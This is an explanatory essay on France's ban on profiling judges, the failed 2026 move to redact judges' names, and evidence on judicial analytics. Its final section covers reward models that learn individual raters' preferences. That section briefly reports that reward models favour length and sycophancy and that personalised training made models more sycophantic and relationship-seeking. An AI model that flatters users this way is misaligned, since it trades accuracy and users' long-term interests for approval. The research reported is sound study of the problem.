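Article 33 has no exception for research. Zambrano's study of French family judges used pseudonyms in its results, but its models still analysed and predicted the rulings of individual judges. A researcher could defend the study by citing the Constitutional Council's account of the ban's purpose, since readers who can't identify a judge can't put pressure on that judge or try to get that judge for their case. This defence is strong, but it weakens if readers can match the published details to judgments online.

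A law firm that counts a judge's rulings for its own use has a weaker defence. A private profile can influence where the firm files just as well as a public one, and strategic choice of court is one of the two harms the Council named. The firm could reply that lawyers have always studied the judges they appear before, and that reading ten of a judge's rulings is ordinary preparation. Counting how many of the ten went each way is a small further step, but it is hard to call it anything but analysis.

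No case seems to have reached a court, so no court has settled these questions. Ludet's working group heard from more than 60 people in 2025, including judges, lawyers, clerks, publishers and legal technology companies, and found no prosecutions for profiling in the six years since the ban. There is no public sign of a prosecution since then, or of any sanction by the CNIL.

Ludet found that the ban has deterred legal publishers and technology companies from using the data to profile judges, so the lack of prosecutions doesn't by itself show that it has failed. But he concluded that profiling continues in private, often starting with a simple search engine query, and that some of it is used to choose a favourable court. Nobody checks whether people comply, and French prosecutors can do little about an offender abroad.

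The evidence that companies comply with the ban is stronger than the evidence that profiling continues in secret. A company that sold profiles of French judges would have to advertise them, so their absence from the market is easy to confirm. Private profiling is hard to observe, and Ludet relies on what people said at the hearings, without estimating how common it is. If he is right, the ban has left only profiles in private files, such as a law firm's, where judges never see them and cannot correct mistakes. Judges could check and dispute the rates on SupraLegem because visitors could open every decision behind them.

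### Should published judgments name the judge?

By 2025, many who had accepted the 2019 compromise no longer did. Witnesses told Ludet's group that they had changed their minds because of growing threats against judges, people's behaviour on social media and the abilities of AI systems. A Senate report of December 2024 had already recommended removing the names of judges and clerks from open data, and the justice minister set up Ludet's group two months later.

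The Union syndicale des magistrats (USM), the largest judges' union, made the same case in a note of May 2025. It argued that publishing names puts an insidious and unjustified pressure on judges, and that bulk publication lets people build statistical models even though profiling judges is a crime (Union syndicale des magistrats, 2025). A month later, the USM and a union of court staff wrote to ask the minister for systematic redaction (UNSA-SJ et Union syndicale des magistrats, *Suite de la proposition portée par l’UNSA-SJ et l’USM*, 2025).

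Ludet's group agreed almost unanimously that courts should redact the names of judges, clerks and lawyers before publication. It considered the danger to judges' safety separately from the danger of profiling. In its hearings, the group found only one confirmed safety incident that came from open data, in which other holidaymakers demanded that a judge on vacation explain decisions they had found online. Most threats come earlier, during the trial, when everyone in the courtroom knows who the judge is.

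Redacting names after the trial would therefore prevent few of the threats that judges now receive. The group recommended it as a precaution, because nobody can withdraw a name once it has spread online. The existing protection is also hard for judges to use, because they have to know that publication is coming, identify a risk and justify the request in time. Witnesses said that few people knew about the procedure, that it was slow and that courts applied it very inconsistently.

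One argument for redacting judges' names is based on the profiling ban. If nobody may lawfully use the names to study how judges decide, the names have no commercial value, and publishing them mainly helps people who ignore the law. Several legal publishers gave this argument some support by telling the group that they needed the parties' names to follow a dispute through the courts, but not the judges' names.

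That argument works only if a judge's name has no important use apart from statistics, which opponents of redaction disputed. The Syndicat de la magistrature and several lawyers' unions cited Article 15 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, under which society may hold every public official to account. They argued that judges give better reasons for their decisions when they know their names will appear, and that hiding the names would deepen public distrust. The lawyers who plead before the highest courts added that a party may need to know a judge's background to decide whether to ask for another judge.

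Ludet thought these critics were confusing the trial with what happens after it. The parties would still know who was judging them, the public could still attend the hearing, and the original judgment would still carry the judge's name. This answers the point about holding trials in public, but it is a weaker answer to the lawyers. A party may want to see how their judge treated similar people in the past, and those cases would be much harder to find in a database that left out judges' names.

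Redaction could also widen the gap between those with money and everyone else. A large law firm holds complete copies of the judgments in its own cases. With enough of them, it could train software to recognise each judge's writing style and then identify who wrote many of the nameless judgments online. An ordinary citizen, who has one judgment at most, could not do this. Ludet acknowledges that language-processing tools can pick up a writer's style, and the Hebrew-language models described earlier closely imitated the style of individual judges.

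One of the group's own proposals would add to this advantage. The Court of Cassation would supply less heavily redacted judgments to professional users, such as publishers and technology companies, under contracts that would restrict how they used the data and require them to pay. The profiling ban would still apply to these customers, but the public would have to trust them to obey it, because nobody else would have the data to check.

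### Article 10 of the 2026 bill

The government took up the idea in March 2026, in Article 10 of the Sénat's *Projet de loi sur la justice criminelle et le respect des victimes*, a bill on criminal justice and victims. At the end of that month, the Union syndicale des magistrats (2026), which had just won 61% of the vote in the profession's elections, sent its comments to the senators in charge of the bill.

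Bergantz and Miller (2026) explain in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles* that Article 10 would have required courts to redact the names of judges, lay judges, prosecutors, clerks and lawyers from every judgment in the open data. Courts would also have had to redact these names from copies given to outsiders on request, since otherwise anyone could have recovered a name by asking for a copy.

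The bill kept the profiling offence. Bergantz and Miller, the two deputies who reported on the bill for the National Assembly, asked why the offence was still necessary if the names were to be redacted. The justice ministry replied that digital tools might still identify some judges, particularly in small courts where one person handles all the cases of one type.

The Senate, the upper house, accepted the article with one change. It took lawyers off the list because their safety was less at risk than that of court staff and because their representatives opposed redaction. Lawyers' representatives wanted judges' names to stay, but said that if those were removed, lawyers' names should be removed too. The Senate passed the bill on 14 April 2026.

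The National Assembly was more hostile. In June its law committee voted to delete Article 10 and then rejected the whole bill. The full chamber still debated the bill, and it too adopted amendments deleting the article. In *Amendement n° 6*, Houlié (2026) argued that redaction would make judgments harder to understand and weaken the analysis of case law. In *Amendement n° 26*, K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026) stressed that open data serves the general interest.

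Houlié had also signed the 2018 amendment that created the profiling ban. The two positions are compatible, since the 2019 compromise was to publish the names and punish their misuse. But they rely heavily on an offence that nobody seems to have prosecuted.

Deputies at both ends of the political spectrum opposed Article 10 in amendments published by the Assemblée nationale. Those from the left-wing party La France insoumise invoked Article 15 of the 1789 Declaration, but accepted that specific situations can justify anonymity. Those from the far-right National Rally argued that judges rule in the name of the French people and so can't remain anonymous. National Rally politicians have often criticised judges by name, and the unions' fear of personal attacks may be one reason the two sides read the same principle so differently.

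The two chambers had passed different texts, so a joint committee of deputies and senators negotiated a final version, which did not restore the redaction of names. The committee's text, in the annex to the Assemblée nationale's *2e séance du 8 juillet 2026* (2026), has only the word "Supprimé" (deleted) under Article 10. The committee also dropped the clause that would have set a starting date for redaction, and the Sénat's printed version is the same.

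The government then proposed only one change to the joint text, to Article 2, on the criminal courts. The Senate gave its final approval the next day, as the Sénat's *Séance du 9 juillet 2026* (2026) shows. The bill became law 2026-651 of 23 July 2026. The justice ministry's guide, Direction des affaires criminelles et des grâces' *Entrée en vigueur des dispositions pénales de la loi n° 2026-651* (2026), explains when the law's criminal provisions take effect.

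The 2019 rules therefore still apply. Published judgments name the judge unless the court's president decides that this would threaten someone's safety or privacy, and profiling the judge remains a crime. The rules will soon cover more judgments. The courts have so far published mostly civil and administrative decisions, but according to the timetable that Bergantz and Miller give, the criminal courts of first instance are due to start publishing their judgments on all but the most minor offences on 31 December 2026. It will then be much easier to calculate how severely a judge sentences, which is the example that those who proposed the 2018 amendment had in mind.

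## Should the profiling of judges be allowed?

No other country seems to have copied the French ban on profiling judges. In *Judging by the Numbers*, McGill and Salyzyn (2021) argue that Canada should not, because people should be free to analyse information that is already public. They point out that under a similar law, a Canadian could go to prison for reporting how often each Supreme Court judge dissented. Cesta's review of the debate, *The Regulation of Judicial Analytics* (2024), found that other scholars who have considered exporting the ban also oppose doing so, but that there is hardly any research on what profiling does to judges, litigants or the law. Supporters and opponents mostly argue from effects that nobody has measured directly, although similar practices provide some useful evidence.

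### Does profiling reveal unfairness?

Supporters say that profiling can reveal unequal treatment that no single case would show. Opponents reply that it confuses a judge's bias with the mix of cases the judge hears. Both arguments came up in an Australian dispute over Judge Street of the Federal Circuit Court.

In 2015, Street rejected an application to review a migration decision. The applicant appealed, alleging bias, and produced evidence that Street had rejected 252 of 254 such applications. *Data and Judicial Impartiality* (Ghezelbash, Dorostkar and colleagues, 2022) adds that he had granted none of the contested ones, while the average success rate over a comparable period was more than 10%. A judge who drew 254 cases at random from a pool in which 10% deserved to succeed would grant two or fewer only about once in a billion tries. Luck therefore can't explain Street's record, but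 the mix of cases he was given might, because the heads of Australian federal courts have broad discretion over which judge hears which case.

The appeal failed. Under the legal test for bias, the appeal judges had to decide whether a fair-minded observer might reasonably fear that a judge was not impartial. They held that raw statistics meant little without an analysis of the individual decisions, and that even if some or all of those decisions were wrong, such an observer would allow for human frailty. A record that does not meet this test can still be a good reason to look more closely at the judge's decisions.

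Four years later, researchers at Macquarie University looked more closely. Cesta reports that Street had by then rejected 830 of 844 applications, and that appeal courts had overturned 91 of those rejections. A judge who had simply drawn weak cases should rarely be overturned. A full comparison would also need the reversal rates of colleagues with similar cases, but case mix could explain a low success rate much more easily than it could explain 91 reversals. After wide press coverage, the court announced that Street was receiving mentoring.

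Some judges think they are accountable enough without statistics. Thomas Bathurst, as chief justice of New South Wales, argued that judges already give their reasons in public, face appeals and answer for their use of public money. Stewart and Stuhmcke quote him with approval in *Judicial analytics and Australian courts*. But an appeal court reviews one ruling at a time, so it could have upheld each of the Miami asylum rulings described earlier without learning how much the judges differed.

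The case-mix objection is still serious, and courts can do more than anyone else to answer it. In 2022, Ghezelbash and Dorostkar helped launch a database of more than 6,700 Australian refugee cases, in which applicants' average success rate ranged from 0.6% to 23.0% depending on the judge. The court responded that nobody could assess raw statistics without the context of the decisions and the judges' reasons. Ghezelbash and colleagues propose that courts supply that context themselves and assign comparable cases to judges at random.

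Short records can also lead to unfair accusations. McGill and Salyzyn imagine a judge who has heard only five bail cases involving racialised defendants and denied bail in 80% of them, while colleagues denied it in between 50% and 60% of such cases. The difference looks damning, but five cases are too few to support an accusation.

Newspapers don't always explain such limits clearly. In 2018, the *Australian Financial Review* reported that 39 of the 69 judges on Australia's Federal Court had taken more than a year to write a judgment, and named them. The reporter conceded that many of the 11,000 cases in the data were one-day procedural hearings, and a court spokesman called the analysis "fundamentally flawed", as Stewart and Stuhmcke recount.

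### Do judges change when someone publishes their figures?

The best evidence comes from a reporting rule for American federal trial judges. Twice a year, the courts publish the Six-Month List, which names judges who have motions pending for more than six months or civil cases more than three years old. These judges have life tenure and fixed salaries, so embarrassment is the only penalty for appearing on the list.

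A study by Miguel de Figueiredo, Alexandra Lahav and Peter Siegelman found that judges close substantially more cases and decide more motions in the week before each cut-off date for the list. Staff also plan around these dates. Magistrate Judge Reid Neureiter explained that a motion filed in May won't reach the list until the following March, so a law clerk may feel free to leave it for months (Colorado Politics, 2023).

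Because the list has only two cut-off dates a year, two motions filed a few days apart can have deadlines almost six months apart. Researchers can therefore compare similar motions under different amounts of pressure. Judges finish the matters under the most pressure about 14% sooner than those under the least. But later delays cancel out part of the time saved, and appeal courts are more likely to reverse the decisions. Across all matters, the list reduces the time taken by about 4%.

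*Nudges for Judges* (2021) contains a simple economic model of this trade-off. A judge divides effort between speed (a₁), which the public can observe, and procedural fairness (a₂), which it can't. If effort on one comes at the expense of the other, increasing the strength b of the incentive to look fast raises effort on speed and lowers effort on fairness (∂a₁/∂b > 0 and ∂a₂/∂b < 0). The same reasoning applies to a published grant rate. A judge could bring the rate closer to the court's average without reading any file more carefully.

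The list of overdue motions in Colorado's federal trial court shrank from 272 in March 2023 to 235 that September and 70 six months later. The total was 73 in September 2024, when Daniel Domenico, the judge who had historically topped the list, had none, according to Colorado Politics' *Federal judges' backlog holds steady on Colorado's district court* (2025). Publicity may have contributed to the drop, but the counts can't separate its effect from other causes, such as new judges or fewer filings.

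De Figueiredo, Lahav and Siegelman concluded that the list does more harm than good and recommended abolishing it. Thomas (2018) agrees in *Take Down the List*. As a second-best option, De Figueiredo, Lahav and Siegelman suggest publishing more information, such as the average or median time each judge takes. An average has no cut-off date, so judges would have less reason to rush out a decision in the last week of March.

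The list measures only how fast judges work, and nobody has run a similar test on published rates of granting or refusing. A judge can clear a backlog without changing any view of the law, but has to decide some cases differently to change a grant rate. There is evidence that some judges will do so for people who can affect their careers. McGill and Salyzyn cite research which found that appeal judges in contention for a seat on the US Supreme Court voted more often in line with the president's preferences while the seat was open.

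Publication can also prompt a whole court to act. In 2012, Sean Rehaag, a Canadian law professor, studied 23,000 requests for permission to challenge refugee decisions and found that the grant rates of individual Federal Court judges ranged from 1% to 77%. The court later adopted measures to reduce the variation, and Rehaag did a second study in 2018 to assess them. There seems to be no comparable research on patent examiners, even though companies sell statistics about them.

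Judges can also improve a score without improving their work. Murray Gleeson, then chief justice of Australia, said in 2004 that his court could make large productivity gains by separately counting matters that it listed and heard together. McGill and Salyzyn worry that judges may game scores more subtly, by choosing words or precedents that analytics software will score well. They give no example of a judge who has done this.

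### Would pressure towards the average be bad?

Critics fear that judges with unusual statistics will start to rule more like their colleagues. National Magazine's *Forecasting the Supreme Court's work* reports that Salyzyn and McGill have warned of this "flattening" effect. Cesta knows of no study that measures this pressure, and mentions a survey in which 142 Australian judges raised no concern about analytics when asked about judicial independence. The judges may not have been forthcoming, and Cesta expects American judges would answer differently, because websites rate them and a business lobby ranks their courts.

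Whether such a drift would be harmful depends on which judges were right. Suppose nine judges on a court grant 10% of a certain kind of claim and the tenth grants 40%. If 10% is the correct rate, pressure on the tenth judge removes an error. If 40% is correct, the pressure pushes the only judge who was deciding well toward the wrong rate. Convergence always reduces noise, but it can increase the court's shared bias. A statistic that compares judges with their colleagues can't distinguish the two situations, so it is a poor target for judges.

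A judge's one-sided record can be a good reason to ask questions. Justice Sarah Derrington, who led the Australian Law Reform Commission, said that a chief judge who learned that a colleague had never ruled for a refugee might check what kinds of cases the colleague had received and how the appeals had gone, and then ask whether the colleague had reflected on possible biases.

This kind of feedback doesn't require publication. Ghezelbash and colleagues cite a 2012 review of 140 healthcare studies, which concluded that auditing practitioners and telling them the results can improve their work. They believe publishing the results would have a stronger effect than sharing them privately. But medicine often has an agreed standard to audit against, such as the right treatment for diabetes, and there is no agreed target for a judge's grant rate. Ghezelbash and colleagues acknowledge that there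 is little research on feedback to judges, and they propose trials comparing private with public feedback.

### Who is exposed to pressure and threats?

McGill and Salyzyn compare analytics to workplace surveillance and expect it to burden women and racialised judges most, because they already face more scrutiny. The Six-Month List offers some support, since its effects are larger among younger, non-white and female judges. That pattern fits the idea that these judges have more to lose from a bad figure, but it doesn't show that anyone used the list against them.

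Career pressure threatens judges more when their jobs are not secure. The Trump administration, for example, has removed American immigration judges with high grant rates. A French-style ban would not have protected them, because the government employs them and holds the records of their decisions. The ban might only have stopped outsiders from noticing which judges were losing their jobs.

There is less evidence that profiles endanger judges physically. The French inquiry described earlier found one confirmed safety incident that came from published judgments. In the United States, a lawyer who had brought a case before the federal judge Esther Salas went to her home in 2020, killed her son and wounded her husband. Congress responded with a law that helps federal judges remove home addresses and similar details from public view. A profile of rulings contains no address, but a headline about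 the country's harshest judge could still draw an angry person's attention to that judge. Restricting personal details protects judges from such people without hiding how they decide cases.

### Do the tools narrow the gap between rich and poor parties?

Supporters of profiling argue, as the French deputies did, that public statistics give newcomers some of what experienced lawyers already know about a judge. Stewart and Stuhmcke fear that analytics will instead become another advantage for the most experienced and best-funded litigants.

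No study has measured which of these effects is larger, but current prices favour the second. McGill and Salyzyn estimate that a commercial service costs each user at least several hundred dollars a month. They also cite a survey of 163 professionals at large law firms, in which 70% of the firms used legal analytics. LexisNexis, which sells such tools, helped run the survey.

Basic profiles are becoming much less work to produce. Rehaag's team spent hundreds of hours reading and coding cases for the 2012 study, but the 2018 study automated that work with adapted computer code. TRAC already publishes free statistics on American immigration judges. If such tools spread, the gap in knowledge should narrow, because newcomers learn the most from a free profile.

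Even if profiles were free, some people could do more with them than others. An asylum applicant who reads that the judge grants 5% of claims can't ask for another judge and, without a lawyer, can do little to strengthen the case. A company with the same information about its own judge can raise its settlement offer, hire another expert or prepare an appeal. Free profiles could therefore leave the gap in results between parties with and without lawyers unchanged, or widen it. Researchers could test this by introducing a free tool in some courts before others and comparing how the two groups fare.

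### Does profiling turn argument from the law to the person?

Stewart and Stuhmcke worry most about the effect on the law itself. Judges develop the law by ruling on the arguments that lawyers bring them, so if lawyers use predictions to decide which cases to settle and which arguments to make, those predictions will gradually influence the law too. In Waco, for instance, defendants had nearly stopped asking Judge Albright to throw out patents early, which gave him fewer chances to reconsider his approach and the appeals court fewer chances to correct it.

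Stewart and Stuhmcke admit that lawyers in specialised fields have always known which arguments persuade which judges. Data makes this knowledge more reliable and easier to share. Using it to tailor arguments is sometimes good advocacy. If a lawyer knows that a judge doubts a line of precedent and takes extra care to defend it, the judge hears a better answer to a real legal question.

Other tailoring would exploit traits that have nothing to do with the law. Shefet (2020), in *Profiling of judges*, compares the profiling of judges with that of consumers, which companies use to capture attention and sometimes to persuade. In an experiment Shefet describes, judges set a fine for a noisy nightclub. The average fine was about three times as large when the club was called "Club 11866" as when it was called "Club 58", although the facts were the same. A lawyer could exploit this effect without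 profiling individual judges, because it appeared across a group of them. Profiling adds a danger only where judges differ in their weaknesses, and there is no good evidence yet of how often lawyers find and use such differences.

Stewart and Stuhmcke would discourage using irrelevant personal information, such as a judge's school or social associations. Pre/Dicta uses judges' biographies in its forecasts, which is almost exactly what they object to.

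### The Council of Europe's position

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that promotes human rights, takes a cautious view. Its commission on the efficiency of justice, CEPEJ, adopted an ethical charter on AI in courts in 2018. An appendix sorts uses of AI into four classes:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| To be encouraged | Better searching of case law |
| Possible, with considerable methodological precautions | Help in drawing up compensation scales |
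| To be considered after further scientific studies | Profiling judges, predicting decisions |
| To be considered with the most extreme reservations | Profiling individuals in criminal cases |

The charter objects to profiling judges mainly because the figures will reflect outside influences more than bias. It argues that a court in a poor area will produce different results whoever sits there. That is true of comparisons between areas, but much less true of comparisons between judges who are randomly assigned cases from the same pool. The charter also calls it pointless to profile the members of a panel that decides together and publishes no dissents. It is more favourable to giving judges detailed assessments of their own work that only they can see. Its accompanying study suggests keeping professionals' names out of the raw databases that courts release, while still letting people find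 out who sat on a particular case.

The further studies have been slow to appear. CEPEJ's *2ème rapport sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle (IA) dans le système judiciaire* (2026) covers 176 digital tools for courts and lawyers, mostly in Europe. Of the 51 that CEPEJ added in 2025, only two predict the outcomes of disputes, and the report doesn't discuss judge profiling. It finds that countries still have no systematic way of collecting data on what these tools do. It quotes the European Union's AI Act, which classes systems as high-risk if they help judicial authorities research and apply the law. That wording covers tools that judges use but seems to leave out tools that lawyers use to study judges.

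### Germany's lawful judge

Germany's constitution protects litigants from hand-picked judges by providing that no one may be removed from the jurisdiction of their lawful judge. Before each year begins, a committee of judges at each court sets general rules for distributing the coming cases, based on criteria such as the subject of the dispute, the order of arrival or the first letter of a party's name. Neither the government nor the court's president can then choose a judge for a particular case.

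These rules determine which judge hears a case, but they don't necessarily keep the judge's name secret. If a court distributes cases by the defendant's surname, a plaintiff suing someone called Müller may be able to work out who will hear the case. A profile of that judge would help the plaintiff estimate the chance of winning, but the plaintiff couldn't get a different judge without suing someone else. The rules give less protection against choosing a judge when the law allows a suit in several places, as in many German disputes over press reports. The plaintiff can then choose the court, and with it the specialised panel that handles such cases.

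Deciding in advance which judge will hear a case does not stop lawyers from tailoring their arguments to that judge. Suppose a lawyer can lead with either of two arguments. Half of the judges accept the first argument 60% of the time and the second 30% of the time, and the other half do the reverse. Without a profile, the lawyer wins 45% of cases on average. With an accurate one, the lawyer wins 60%, whether the judge was assigned by lottery or by a German distribution plan. Choosing the judge would not raise that rate, because every judge in this example accepts the better argument 60% of the time.

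Predictable assignment can make it easier to tailor arguments to a judge. A German plaintiff who knows the likely judge can write the original claim for that judge, while an American plaintiff in a court that assigns judges at random has to file before learning who the judge is. The defendant can tailor its arguments too, which may cancel out some of the advantage if both sides can afford good profiles.

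### Free speech in the United States

A ban would be hard to justify under American law, because the First Amendment protects the publication of truthful information on public matters. In *Landmark Communications v. Virginia* (1978), the Supreme Court overturned a newspaper's conviction for naming a judge under confidential investigation. The Court held that harm to judges' reputations was not a sufficient reason to punish accurate reporting.

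A later case, *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), involved a business similar to judicial analytics. Companies bought pharmacy records, worked out what each doctor prescribed, and sold the results to drug manufacturers, whose salespeople used them to tailor their pitches. Vermont restricted this use of the records unless the doctor consented. The Supreme Court struck down the restriction because it singled out certain speakers and a certain kind of message. Together, the two cases suggest that a law like France's would fail in the United States, although neither was about statistics on judges. A court or agency might still decline to release its records in a convenient form, since a right to publish data doesn't include a right to receive it.

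### Rules short of a ban

Stewart and Stuhmcke propose that courts issue ethical guidelines for anyone who analyses judges. Analysts would have to explain why their data was relevant and whether their methods were reliable. Cesta sees little reason not to adopt such guidelines, but doubts they would restrain a careless journalist or a company convinced of its own good intentions. McGill and Salyzyn consider a quality mark for tools that pass an expert review. They note that the market may be too small to fund it, and that only the makers of expensive products might apply.

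McGill and Salyzyn prefer a free public tool from a non-profit organisation, similar to the free database of Canadian case law that lawyers already fund. The Australian Law Reform Commission has recommended that federal courts develop a policy on statistical analysis of judges' decisions, partly because outsiders will do the analysis anyway. It did not tell courts to publish the results.

These proposals suit the evidence better than a ban. Profiles can expose differences that appeals miss, and a ban leaves private profiles to those who can afford them. But the Six-Month List is a warning against publishing a single number and expecting judges to improve. A court that publishes grant rates should also assign comparable cases at random and publish the number of cases behind each rate, the range of rates that chance alone would produce, and the results of appeals.

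## Can an AI system learn what a particular rater likes?

An analyst profiling a judge has to find the rulings and work out who made them. Developers of AI systems can have a tidier record of their human raters, because their own software can log which answers each rater compared and which one they chose. Standard training ignores who made each choice. Reward models that take the rater into account predict the choices of simulated raters far better than ordinary reward models do, but so far they predict those of real raters only slightly better.

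### How a reward model learns from choices

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind this kind of training, gives the example of a person who asked two models who the South African president was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the person preferred the second answer.

Call the prompt x and the two answers y₁ and y₂. A reward model gives each answer a score, r(x, y). A formula called the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

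P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

P is the probability that a rater who sees prompt x prefers y₁ to y₂. The function σ converts any number z into a value between 0 and 1, and e is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%.

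Training fits the model's probabilities to the recorded choices by changing the model in small steps to reduce its total loss. The loss for each choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the rater picked. A probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 10% gives a loss of about 2.3.

Nothing in this formula stands for the rater, so the model treats every choice as if one average person had made it. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, add the missing term. For a rater h, the score becomes:

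r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of numbers describing the answer, such as how long or how formal it is. The list w_h contains rater h's weights, which are positive for features the rater likes and negative for features the rater dislikes. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The model learns one set of features from all the raters' choices, and only the weights differ between raters. To adapt the model to a new rater, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits a few weights.

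### What knowing the rater is worth

Suppose two raters judge equally often, and each time they choose between a short answer and a long one. Rater A prefers the short answer 80% of the time and Rater B prefers it 30% of the time. A system that can't tell them apart does best by always giving short answers, which wins 55% of comparisons. A system that can tell them apart does best by giving A short answers and B long ones, which wins 80% of the time with A and 70% with B, or 75% overall.

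If the only feature is shortness (1 for a short answer, 0 for a long one), the pooled model gives it a weight of 0.20, a weak preference for short answers that neither person has. The personal weights are 1.39 for A and −0.85 for B.

The gain depends on the raters preferring opposite answers. If B preferred the short answer 60% of the time, a system that always gave the short answer would win 70% of comparisons, and knowing the rater wouldn't help because the short answer would be the better choice for both. Barreto and colleagues show that, in general, knowing who will judge can raise the best achievable win rate and never lowers it.

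Pooling can hide strong disagreement. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) points out that if one user prefers a formal answer and another prefers a casual one, an ordinary reward model gives the two answers nearly equal scores and satisfies neither user. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the rater's identity "hidden context" because it affects the choice but the reward model never receives it. They proved that a pooled model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that it beats the alternatives.

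This rule doesn't account for how much each person cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of the students who rate it come from high-income families. They would rather read about other things than the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose that 80% of raters gain one unit of benefit from the omission and the other 20% lose ten units. The average student is then 1.2 units worse off, but raters still prefer the answer without the grant in 80% of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer. It can detect that people disagree, but it can't identify which people hold which preference.

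### How a model could tell who is judging

The most direct clue is a rater identifier in the training data. Barreto and colleagues note that including one takes developers little effort, because they already have the information, and that it doesn't have to reveal a name. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides such data for research. The study recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers on a sliding scale. Every score links to a pseudonymous identifier and a detailed profile of the participant. In the American sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared with three others.

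A system can also use a person's history, such as a chatbot's memory of its user. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from different models. It grouped the questions by user and had a language model write a short description of each user's preferences, interests and style based on their questions.

Even without stored history, an AI system may be able to identify the rater from the prompt's subject or style. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, and their backgrounds slightly predicted their topics. Older people, for example, talked more about elections and travel. Kirk and colleagues tested links between personal traits and topics, and about 11% were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. But people with very different backgrounds often asked the same thing. One cluster of prompts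 asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. The subject should be a better clue in a small team where one person does all the security reviews, but it can't help identify the rater if the developer assigns prompts at random.

Finally, someone may tell the system the judge's role, for instance that a nurse will read its answer. The nearest evidence, which concerns demographic descriptions, is discouraging. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained a language model to predict how individuals would label texts. According to *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), the training improved the predictions, but the demographic information did not help. A professional role might be more useful than age or gender, since it indicates what the person will check for.

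### Habits that a model picks up by accident

Developers personalise a system on purpose when they add a rater term or give a chatbot a memory. But a system can also learn a rater's habits without anyone intending it, because an ordinary reward model's score depends partly on the prompt.

Suppose that Rater A mostly judges answers about programming and Rater B mostly judges answers about poetry, so that the topic identifies the rater 90% of the time. An ordinary reward model will learn that short answers do well on programming and long ones on poetry, even though the data contain no rater identifiers. A system trained on its scores will win 70% of comparisons, compared with 55% for a system that always gives short answers and 75% for one that always knows who the rater is. A developer who noticed the pattern might reasonably conclude that programming questions call for short answers.

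*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) found early evidence that models pick up such clues. Its annotators wrote test questions rather than rating answers, but the concern was the same, that a model may learn a person's habits instead of the task. The study covered three collections of language exercises by 84, 132 and 380 annotators, in which a few people had written a large share of the material.

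When Geva and colleagues told the language model BERT who had written each question, its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on a dataset of science questions and by less than two points on the other datasets. BERT could also recognise some annotators from their writing alone. On a dataset of common-sense questions, its scores for recognising the five most prolific annotators ranged from 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

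This familiarity with particular annotators made BERT look more capable than it was. On the science questions, its accuracy fell by up to 23 percentage points when the test questions came from annotators absent from the training data. To check whether those annotators had simply written harder questions, the researchers moved 10 to 30 percent of one prolific annotator's questions into the training data. On the science and common-sense collections, accuracy on that person's other questions rose by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that BERT had needed to learn the person's habits. On the largest collection, with about 400,000 examples, BERT recognised annotators poorly and the extra examples made little difference.

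A reward model can also learn shortcuts from pooled choices without having a profile of any individual. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) found that a standard reward model's scores correlated strongly with an answer's length, and to some extent with its tone and its sycophancy, the tendency to say what a person wants to hear at the expense of accuracy.

Deliberate personalisation can also have unintended effects. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that people consistently preferred models trained on PRISM's ratings when they did not know which model they were judging. The same training made the models more sycophantic and increased their attempts to build a relationship with the user. The researchers warn that people may like these traits in a short test but be worse off for them over months or years.

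### Predicting simulated and real raters

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presented one of the first large systems for modelling individual raters. The system was meant to let operators of an online forum choose whose views moderation would follow, so it had to predict how each person would rate a new comment. The data came from 17,280 people who had each rated at least 20 social media comments for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4. On 5,000 new comments, a pooled model had an average error of 0.90 points. Adding traits such as race, gender and politics reduced the error to 0.81, and adding the person's identity reduced it to 0.61. Identity therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement.

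Part of that improvement probably comes from differences in how severe raters are overall. Some people give every comment a higher mark, and Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work on the same data in which adding a fixed correction for each person made predictions far more accurate. Severity cancels out in pairwise choices, so information about the rater is less useful for predicting them.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses a handful of a person's past choices between pairs of answers to infer their tastes, which it represents with a hidden variable, z. Because a few choices leave room for doubt, the system estimates a range of likely values for z. The reward model then uses z to score each answer, so the system doesn't need the person's name or demographic profile.

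Poddar and colleagues tested this method on two simulated users, one of whom always chose the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one. A pooled model predicted 49.8% of their choices and the new method predicted 74.8%. With four simulated users, the figures were 53.5% and 61.5%. These comparisons favour personalisation by design, because the researchers left out pairs on which all the users agreed, and no pooled model can do better than chance on two users who always disagree. They acknowledged that they had to create their own data because no large enough set of realistic data from diverse people existed.

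Artificial users are still common in this research. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates its method on three widely used tests. Two define each user by a quality the user values in an answer, and the third creates users by mixing existing reward models in different proportions.

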